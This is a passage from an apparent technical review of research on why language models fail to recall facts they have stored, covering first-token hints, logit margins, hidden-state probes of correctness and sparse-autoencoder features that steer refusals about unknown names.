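The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could then choose correctly with no stored link from the club to the band. This fits the three-step account, because early layers could add "Boardwalk" to the hidden state for "Oasis" without adding "Oasis" to the hidden state for "Boardwalk club". On either explanation, the model has stored the fact but does not recall it from the question alone. If the link runs only one way, though, developers might need to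 change what the model stores, for instance by training it on the fact in both orders.

Rewording mattered much less than direction. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between questions in Wikipedia's wording and natural ones. These tests would miss a rewording that helped the model recall some facts but stopped it recalling as many others. Kim and colleagues found that some errors disappear in certain wordings. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that phrasing, and even unrelated prose in the prompt, can change how much a model relies on memorised facts when the prompt contradicts them.

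### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

This seems odd at first, because a fact such as a bassist's name can't be deduced. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations.

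In the models trained to think, thinking raised both the number of questions with at least one correct answer in eight and the number with seven or eight. More varied answers alone would raise the first number but not the second. In the Gemma models, which only had an instruction to reason step by step, the first number rose and the second fell, so variety may explain most of the change in those models.

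Alternatively, a model might infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and that new bands played there. Such inference should also work for some facts that the model never stored, but thinking recovered fewer than 20% of those.

Calderon and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that thinking helps a model find a fact it has stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and identifies two mechanisms. One is extra computation, which can help whatever the text says. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's thoughts with a dummy sequence. The other is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve. For example, a model asked about the Boardwalk might first list Manchester bands of the early 1990s. People do something similar when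 they can't remember a name and go over what else they know about the person.

Inference is harder to rule out than the 20% figure makes it seem because, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Still, inference is a poor explanation for how a model recovers arbitrary names and dates, so better recall is probably the main effect.

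### How much does the passage give away?

The claim that the strongest models store nearly all the facts in the test depends on the encoding tasks, which give the model a lot of help in the form of a passage, typically about 100 words long. The passage might prime the model by recreating the conditions in which it learned the fact, in which case success shows that the model had stored it. Or the passage might let the model guess a fact it never stored.

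Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts by having Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each passage allowed only one answer and whether that answer took specific knowledge. Only 36% of the candidates passed. The instructions rejected "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", for example, because anyone could add "South Africa". But their example of a good item was a passage about a stadium in Athens that, after refurbishment, hosted the ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A reader who had never heard of the stadium might well guess that.

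Some arithmetic shows how much guessing would matter. Let e be the true share of stored facts and p the chance that the passage lets a model guess a fact it has not stored. The measured rate is then

E = e + (1 − e)p, so e = (E − p) / (1 − p)

GPT-5's measured encoding rate was 95.3%. Its true rate would be 94% if it could guess 20% of the missing facts, 91% if it could guess half, and 77% if it could guess 80%. Even 77% is well above the 62% of facts that GPT-5 directly knew. Guessing could therefore weaken the claim that encoding is nearly complete, but it would have to be extremely successful to remove the recall gap.

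The value of p is unknown. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not simply contain the answers, though a stronger model would also guess better. An experimenter could measure p with passages about events that happened after a model's training ended, since any success on those would have to be guesswork.

### Giving the model the first token

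This problem is easier to control with a much smaller hint. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the equivalent on 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They started each response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

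The first token of an answer can also help someone who doesn't know the answer. Many people would guess Paris if told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P. So Sok and colleagues paired questions of the same type and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had given them, and used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. If the hint worked only by narrowing the options, the model should continue "P" and "L" (for London) with equal confidence.

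Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. A model would score in this range if it had some relevant knowledge for between a fifth and a third of these questions and none for the rest. This is good evidence that the models had stored facts they did not produce, but only for a minority of the hardest errors. The other errors may be encoding failures, or the facts may be stored too weakly for this measure to detect.

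### When the right token loses at the output

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a separate paper whose main title is also *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside models for the point where a right answer loses out to another. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and later five more with up to 14 billion, on 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects.

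They first tested whether the first token of the right answer could be decoded midway through the network. The simplest method applies the model's output step to a middle layer, which shows the tokens that would score highest if the computation stopped there. A token such as "London" might score well just because the question asks for a city, so the right token had to score higher than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same kind.

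In the original eight models, it did so for 23–42% of the failed questions. Two other decoding methods gave 33–43% and 27–31%. A control version of the last method, trained on random labels, gave 10–15%, about what chance would produce with eight decoys. Only 10–16% of the failed questions qualified under all three methods. Some failures clearly involve an answer that is present midway through the model but absent from the output, but the estimate of how many depends a good deal on the method.

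#### The selection margin

At the output, each token's score (its logit) measures how closely the final hidden state h matches that token's output vector W. If a is the right token and b is its strongest rival, the selection margin is

M = h · W_a − h · W_b

and the right token wins only if M is positive. Ruscio and Thompson split the right token's score into the length of its output vector, which is fixed, and its support, which is how far the hidden state points in that vector's direction.

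In the earlier example, The Stone Roses scores 5 and Oasis scores 4, with each treated as a single token, so the margin is −1. Suppose the output vector for Oasis has length 2, giving it a support of 4 / 2 = 2, and the model's correct answers typically have a support of 3. Raising the support for Oasis to 3 raises its score to 6. It also raises the score for The Stone Roses, say to 5.4, because the two output vectors point in partly similar directions, as those for two bands might. The margin is now +0.6, so Oasis scores higher. If The Stone Roses had started at 7, it would have finished at 7.4 and still scored higher than Oasis.

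Ruscio and Thompson made this edit on every failure, setting the right token's support to its median in that model's successful answers. The table shows how often the model then produced the right first token and how often its full answer was correct. The last column gives the share of failures in which the rival token was too far ahead for the edit to work, which can be calculated before making the edit.

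| Model | Right first token | Full answer correct | Rival too far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 38.0% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.7% | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.8% | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 92.5% | 35.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.5% | 34.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 89.9% | 31.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 33.0% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.0% | 33.9% | 13.0% |
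| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.8% | 20.7% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.2% | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.3% | 34.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.9% | 29.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.4% | 37.1% | 14.3% |

The right token mostly lacked support of its own. In the first eight models, lowering support for the rival token alone recovered at most 8% of failures, and random changes of the same size recovered almost none. In 67–82% of failures, the average hidden state already favoured the rival, and it tended to favour tokens that are more common in text. But removing the part of the hidden state associated with frequency recovered only 2–5% of the answers.

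The high recovery rates do not show that the models knew the answers. The edit pushes the model towards a token the experimenters looked up, so it can work just as well for a fact the model never learned. It was slightly less successful on failures where the right token could be decoded midway through the model than on other failures with a similar margin.

An earlier version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion, that some models fail because the answer is too weak and others because the rival is too strong. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew that conclusion after they found that their code had normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted every measurement at the output. With the error fixed, the edit recovers 91% of Qwen2.5 3B's failures, whereas the earlier version reported almost no effect on that model. Some comparisons between decodable and other failures in the first eight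 models are still provisional, because the analysis matched records by question text and a few questions occur twice.

#### Why most full answers stayed wrong

In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit produced the right first token for 85% of the failures, but only 38% of the full answers were correct. The edit acts only on the first token, and the model generates the rest without it. A first token is often only part of a word or a common first name. If the answer is John Lennon and the edit produces "John", a model that lacks the answer may continue with a different surname. Some of the recovered tokens also began the name of another possible answer.

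Making a model produce the right first token has much the same effect as writing that token in for it. Sok and colleagues wrote it in as a hint, which corrected 40–50% of errors in most models, on a different set of questions. The share of full answers that were right after the edit (20–38%) is therefore a more realistic guide to what these models could recall than the share of right first tokens (47–93%). The full-answer figure includes some lucky completions and a few answers that were already right but began with a different token, such as an alternative name. It also leaves out facts that the models could recall only with a better hint.

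#### One question, two formats

Ruscio and Thompson found more direct evidence of retrieval failure in questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The differences were as small as "Q:" in place of "Question:", or a missing instruction line. For each of the first eight models, they found 18 to 45 pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt at the same question. They replaced the wrong attempt's hidden state about three quarters of the way through the network with the one from the correct attempt, then let the model finish. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of the pairs, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a different question.

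Both attempts use the same parameters, so a missing fact can't explain why only one succeeds, unless that success was a lucky guess. The transplant also shows that the attempts diverged before the last quarter of the network. Much of the useful support passed through feed-forward networks in the middle and upper layers. This differs somewhat from the three-step account, in which attention does most of the extraction. However, attention did contribute in some models, and Geva and colleagues studied different models and only correct answers.

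### The missing warning

A recall failure alone does not explain why a model names The Stone Roses when it could say "I don't know", and WikiProfile was not designed to test this. Calderon and colleagues told the models to give only a short answer and excluded responses that made no attempt from the score. Those responses and partly correct ones together made up less than 5% of the total, so the models almost always named something, but the instructions may have encouraged that.

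A model also cannot determine whether its own selection margin is positive or negative, because that requires knowing which token is right. The leading token gets the same probability whether The Stone Roses or Oasis leads by 1. Only the size of the lead is available, and a small lead could serve as a warning.

There is evidence that such a warning exists. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, uncertainty at the first token predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC between about 0.6 (barely useful) and 0.85 (fairly good). They also used confidence to search for better answers, having Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters and keep the answer it completed most confidently. Two thirds of the questions had a correct answer among the candidates, but the search gained little because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start.

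Thinking can improve recall, but it takes extra compute, and the strongest models needed it for only 10–20% of the facts in WikiProfile. To think only about those facts, a model must reliably detect that its first answer is likely to be wrong before giving it.

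## What probes of hidden states reveal about knowledge limits

Many probes can predict a model's mistakes fairly well from its hidden states, but recent studies differ on what these probes detect and whether they provide information beyond the model's output probabilities.

### Training and testing a probe

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early correctness probe on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They took most of the facts from tables and made false statements by swapping in values from other rows, for example changing hydrogen's atomic number from 1 to 34. Their probe was a small neural network, while many later studies use a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the hidden state.

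The probe was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7B and 83% of the time for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. These figures come from the best of five layers, so they slightly overstate the probe's accuracy. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses a version of the same probe, avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate set of examples.

A probe can also score well for uninteresting reasons, and Azaria and Mitchell checked several.

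- The probe might learn the subject matter itself, so they always tested it on a topic that they had left out of its training.
- The wording might give the answer away. But the same classifier reached only 54% when they gave it representations from BERT, an older language model.
- The output might contain the same information. They compared the probability of each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". Choosing the more probable version was right only 56% of the time.
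- The probe might memorise its training examples. When they shuffled the labels, it fitted only 62.5% of them, compared with 86.4% of the real ones.

Probes also need to be checked against simple properties of the question, such as its length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe that predicts whether a model's program will work before the model writes it. Prompt length alone gives 0.66, so the probe should be compared with that figure rather than with chance.

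Azaria and Mitchell's probe did worse on statements the model had written itself, which are the ones that matter for fabrication. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, it was right at most 64% of the time, or 71% after they adjusted the cut-off between true and false.

### Truth, recall and preference

Even a probe that passes these checks may detect whether the model is recalling something it learned, or which answer it prefers, rather than what is true. The Boardwalk question shows how these can differ.

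| Answer | True? | Recalled? | Preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis, from a model that learned the fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Stone Roses, from a model that links the club with Manchester and Manchester with that band | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Stone Roses, from a model that learned nothing about the club and is guessing | No | No | Weakly |
| Oasis, which an experimenter gives to a model that would have said The Stone Roses | Yes | Perhaps | No |

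If a dataset consists mostly of recalled facts and blind guesses, a probe for truth, recall or the model's preference will look like a truth detector. Researchers need to include confident errors, such as the Manchester example, to separate truth from recall. They also need correct answers that the model would not have chosen, so that they can separate truth from preference.

It can be hard to identify which answer a model prefers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that mention several candidates as they write out their reasoning. In two model families, a probe on the hidden state just before a mention was much better at identifying the candidate the model was about to write than its final answer. With a different model and task, the probe was better at identifying the final answer. So if a probe detects "Oasis" halfway through the reasoning, the model may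 or may not have decided on that answer.

### The case for hidden self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two measures of a model's confidence. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, predicted from the question alone. They trained the model to make this prediction by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question and teaching it to predict how many would be right.

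For Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no training on other tasks, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only about 0.6 on story completion and school maths problems. P(IK) also rose with relevant documents. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, adding an article about the one in Idaho raised it from 18% to 78%. But they retrained the whole model to produce P(IK), so these results are better evidence of what a model can learn to predict than of what its hidden states contained beforehand.

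P(IK) might also reflect how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers trained two similar models on different text and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average was 0.46 on the questions that only A got right and 0.41 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. A small part of the signal was therefore specific to the model. Questions that divide two similar models tend to be borderline for both, which may have made the gap smaller than it would be on other questions.

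#### Reading the words that matter

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let models answer freely and probed different positions in the response. Errors were easiest to detect at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last token of the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The best measure based on the output, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, reached 0.75. The gap between the probe and the output measure was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.83 and 0.79.

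These probes rarely beat the output score on datasets they weren't trained on, unless the training and test datasets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have different signals of truth for different skills and no universal one.

They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes were good at recognising questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but poor at recognising those to which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). These repeated errors are also the ones a user is least likely to catch by asking again.

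#### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea of hidden knowledge a precise definition. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, score all the answers by some method, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

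The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. A linear probe gave a higher K than every output score in all three models. The probe's advantage over P(True), the best output score, averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

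One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma's six candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Yet Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

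For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. This looks like a retrieval failure in a model whose hidden states still distinguish the correct answer from wrong ones, much as a person may fail to recall a name but pick it out of a list.

It is weaker evidence of a useful warning, because K only compares answers to the same question. To decide whether to answer at all, a model needs a score that means roughly the same thing across questions. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the two right answers scores of 0.47 and 0.08. A rule that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates. The immediate gain in accuracy was also small, from 21.2% to 23.7%, when the probe's highest-scoring answer was chosen from the 1,000 samples.

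Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with scores based on probabilities. Their case would have been stronger if they had also compared it with the text alone. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text can do as well as a probe or better. It also warns that rough automatic marking of answers can create a probe signal where none exists, but Gekhman and colleagues marked answers carefully, using a language model and checking its marks against human judgements.

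### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes mostly detect recall. It illustrates this with Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in text. The paper treats "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct answer, but he worked and taught there and studied elsewhere. "Obama worked in Chicago" would be an accurate example of the same point.

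A probe of hidden states has little basis for separating a true answer from a false one when both draw on real knowledge of the subject. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama worked in the city of" with "Chicago", using the three steps of recall that Geva and colleagues traced. If "worked" is changed to "was born", the same steps occur, and the model writes "Chicago" again if its link between Obama and Chicago is stronger than its link between Obama and Honolulu. Both answers may come with high confidence. If the sentence is instead about Brenda Johnston, whom the model has no information about, and the model writes "Portland", the name contributes very little and the hidden states look different.

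To sort real errors in this way, Cheang and colleagues block attention from the person's name and measure how much the model's predictions change. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P holds the probabilities before the block and Q those after it. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the block cuts the probability of Chicago from 0.9 to 0.1. If all other cities count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.53. If the block instead cuts the probability of Portland from 0.30 to 0.25, the divergence is 0.002. An error counts as "associated" if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise.

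The experiments used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
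| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row suggests that much of the probes' success on unassociated errors comes from recognising obscure people, because page views alone do nearly as well. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless. The last-token probe scored 0.69, which is better than chance, so its signal did not purely reflect recall, but that score is too low to rely on.

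Associated errors made up only 16% of the errors in this dataset, which contains many obscure people. They made up about 29% of errors about the most popular people and about 1% of errors about the least popular. If a chatbot's users mostly ask about well-known subjects, probes might therefore miss a larger share of its errors. The experiments covered only four kinds of fact and two fairly small models, so these shares may not hold for other facts or models.

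#### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues next tested whether training could teach a model to use the signal to refuse questions. They trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors before training, but it refused those that had produced associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

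After training on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of the questions that led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that led to unassociated ones.

Before training, 71% of Llama's answers were wrong. If these refusal rates held across the whole dataset, roughly 49% of the answers it still gave after the first kind of training would be wrong. Associated errors would rise from 16% of all errors to 43%, because training would remove blind guesses and leave most of the confident mistakes.

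### Does a probe know more than the output?

Cheang and colleagues question whether probes detect truth. A separate objection is that a probe may recover only what the right prompt would elicit from the model.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested this on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. From 50 questions with known answers, they calculated a correctness direction,

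d = average hidden state for right answers − average hidden state for wrong answers

and used it to pick out right answers on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge. They compared the result with the model's own choice among lettered options. The direction was less accurate than the best version of the lettered test in all 36 comparisons, by between 3.4 and 26 percentage points. A standard logistic-regression probe did about as well as the direction, and using 200 questions still left a gap of 8 to 13 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly reads out the answer that the model has already settled on.

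This conflicts less with the results of Gekhman and colleagues than it might seem to, because both studies found that a probe beats the raw probability of an answer. When Armstrong and colleagues instead scored each answer by the probability of its text, the direction beat that score in 34 of the 36 comparisons. A lettered list probably helps because the model can compare the options directly, whereas P(True) presents one candidate at a time. But lettered options for an open question require finding candidates first, and for the Boardwalk question those might not include "Oasis".

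The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. This direction was almost unrelated to those from the other benchmarks. A version that used only the answers kept 96% of the accuracy and could also separate true from false in unrelated statements. So the models' hidden states seem to encode that some sentences sound true or false, even when the models output a popular falsehood. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the largest models tested, which suggests that the outputs of larger models catch up with the direction.

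Other recent comparisons also find small gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a strong detector based on the output. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.005 in some settings, and the largest gain was from 0.77 to 0.81, for one model on multiple-choice questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt, including the question's broad level of difficulty. It offers a reason to expect this. A model's hidden states must at some point contain its decision whether to refuse, because the model makes that decision itself, but they may not represent whether an answer is correct, since that also depends on the world.

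### Confident errors about facts a model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) look for such cases by sorting errors by whether the model knows the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. They count a fact as known if the model gives the right answer in all six attempts, and as unknown if it never does. They then ask about the known facts again with differently worded prompts.

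Between 4% and 14% of the known facts produced wrong answers in this second round. Even prompts that were not misleading could cause these errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

To check that the two groups differed in knowledge, Simhi and colleagues steered the hidden states towards the average for correct answers and away from the average for errors. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model has already stored the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts and 5–7% of the errors about unknown facts. This is good evidence that the groups differed, but some of the "unknown" facts were probably stored too. Calderon and colleagues found many facts that a model encodes but cannot recall from a question,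 and six attempts with similar prompts would miss these.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors about known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Methods that flag uncertain answers did much worse on these errors than on errors in general, partly because these errors were selected for high certainty. Linear probes did only slightly worse on them, and extra training on such cases helped a little.

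Cheang and colleagues also found that probes detect confident errors better than output probabilities do, but their probes still did badly on these errors. The difference between the studies may come from the choice of questions. Simhi and colleagues looked at facts that the model could recall under another prompt, so a stored right answer could conflict with the wrong one and leave a trace. Many associated errors may involve no such conflict, because the model may never have learned, for example, who a famous person's mother was.

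### Unknown names and specific answers

Someone who doesn't know a precise answer can sensibly give a vaguer one instead of refusing. For example, someone who knows only that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist could correctly say that he was born in Australia without knowing that it was in Victoria. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether models fall back on vaguer answers. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but say only what they have grounds for.

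The researchers used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could check what the models had read. They replaced real names with invented ones of a similar style and searched the training text for samples of both. The typical real name appeared about 100 to 2,000 times, depending on the kind of fact, while the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

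In models with more than 2 billion parameters, a probe on the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. A second probe, applied just before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be specific or vague. The models still gave specific answers to questions about invented people, which were almost always undesirable because no specific answer could be correct. Srinivas and colleagues also found that the larger models still assigned higher probability to specific wrong answers than to vague correct ones.

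This could be a failure of answer control, since the models' hidden states indicated that a name was unfamiliar but their answers did not reflect this. However, Pythia models learned only to continue text, and a biography rarely says that its subject was born in "a region of his country". Such training should favor specific answers, so the result may not apply to chatbots that developers have trained to admit ignorance. Also, the probe detects whether the model has seen a name, not whether it has learned where that person was born.

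### What kind of warning remains

The best-supported signal in hidden states is one of familiarity and certainty. It shows fairly reliably whether a model has learned much about the subject of a question and whether it is settling firmly on an answer. This is closer to Nelson and Narens's feeling of knowing than to a check on the answer itself. The signal could flag a guess about a club that was missing from the training data. It would be much less useful when a model answers "The Stone Roses" because of the band's strong link with Manchester, since familiarity with Manchester would make the wrong answer look well supported.

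Some evidence suggests that hidden states also carry information about whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. In the 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for surface features, but only 45 of those responses were wrong. Adding hidden states to a stronger baseline that included features of the question raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73, but the margin of error included no gain.

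*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tests this more cleanly by having a model read about an ant's moves on a grid and judge whether a proposed final position is right. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other paths, and a classifier that saw only the position scored exactly 0.50. The researchers found almost no signal in the hidden states when paths were too long for the model to follow. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. This is good evidence that a model can hold information about a specific answer that its output does not fully express, although the task tests calculation, not factual recall.

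## How a model decides whether to answer

A familiarity signal in the hidden states can prevent fabrication only if it affects what the model writes. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts of a model that make it more likely to answer or to say "I don't know", and tested their influence by steering.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such a signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

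x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

where almost all of the amounts a are zero for any given token. Because so few directions are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise, and researchers call it a feature. A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels.

The researchers collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then scored every feature by

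s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

and used the reverse difference to find features for unknown names. To avoid a feature that recognised only basketball players, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four categories was highest.

The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on "20 Angry Men", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

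Unfamiliar names also tend to contain unexpected tokens, so the features might just measure how improbable the tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the features and token probability. They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known-name feature was active on 6% and 13%. The signal carries over to new names, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because many song titles reuse familiar phrases.

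#### What steering did

The next test used 100 questions about unknown names to check whether these features affect refusals. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost 100% of the time in every category. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write to the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. The feature could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

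Steering in the other direction was much less effective. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Overall, the effects were weaker in Llama and the larger Gemma model.

The interventions were large, about twice the length of the hidden state. In one example, only a narrow range of strengths was useful. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B gave a fabricated answer, Berlin. With the unknown-name feature at a strength of 200 to 400, it responded that it had no information. At 500 its output described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 the output began to change his name.

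The same features also affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract a fact about the subject attend more to known names, and that strengthening the unknown-name feature reduces this attention even when the name is known. A mistaken "unknown" signal could therefore cause a retrieval failure as well as an unnecessary refusal. This makes retrieval and monitoring harder to separate, although in the larger Gemma model the top unknown-name feature had little effect on attention.

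A separate feature seemed to signal that an answer might be wrong. It was active on web text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Among questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, answered instead of declining, the feature's activation before the answer began predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73.

### What chat training adds

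Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text, and the second teaches it to behave as a chat assistant. Google trained the sparse autoencoders for Gemma on the base model, yet the features found with them controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses a mechanism already present in the base model. The features' effect on the chat model supports this, though the researchers did not follow the model through training to see how the features became connected to refusal.

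If they are right, a base model should register that something is unfamiliar but seldom mention it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested this by training a small model of 318 million parameters entirely on classical Chinese, with no chat training. They measured its surprise at a passage by its perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the N tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30.

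Researchers wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones and 92 that attached an invented action to a real event. In one of the mixed prompts, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

The model's wording did not reflect this surprise. It used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the conventions of classical Chinese, from which the model learned such phrases as a form of politeness. An official might say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The difference is uncertain because the statistical test treated seven snapshots of a single training run as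 independent.

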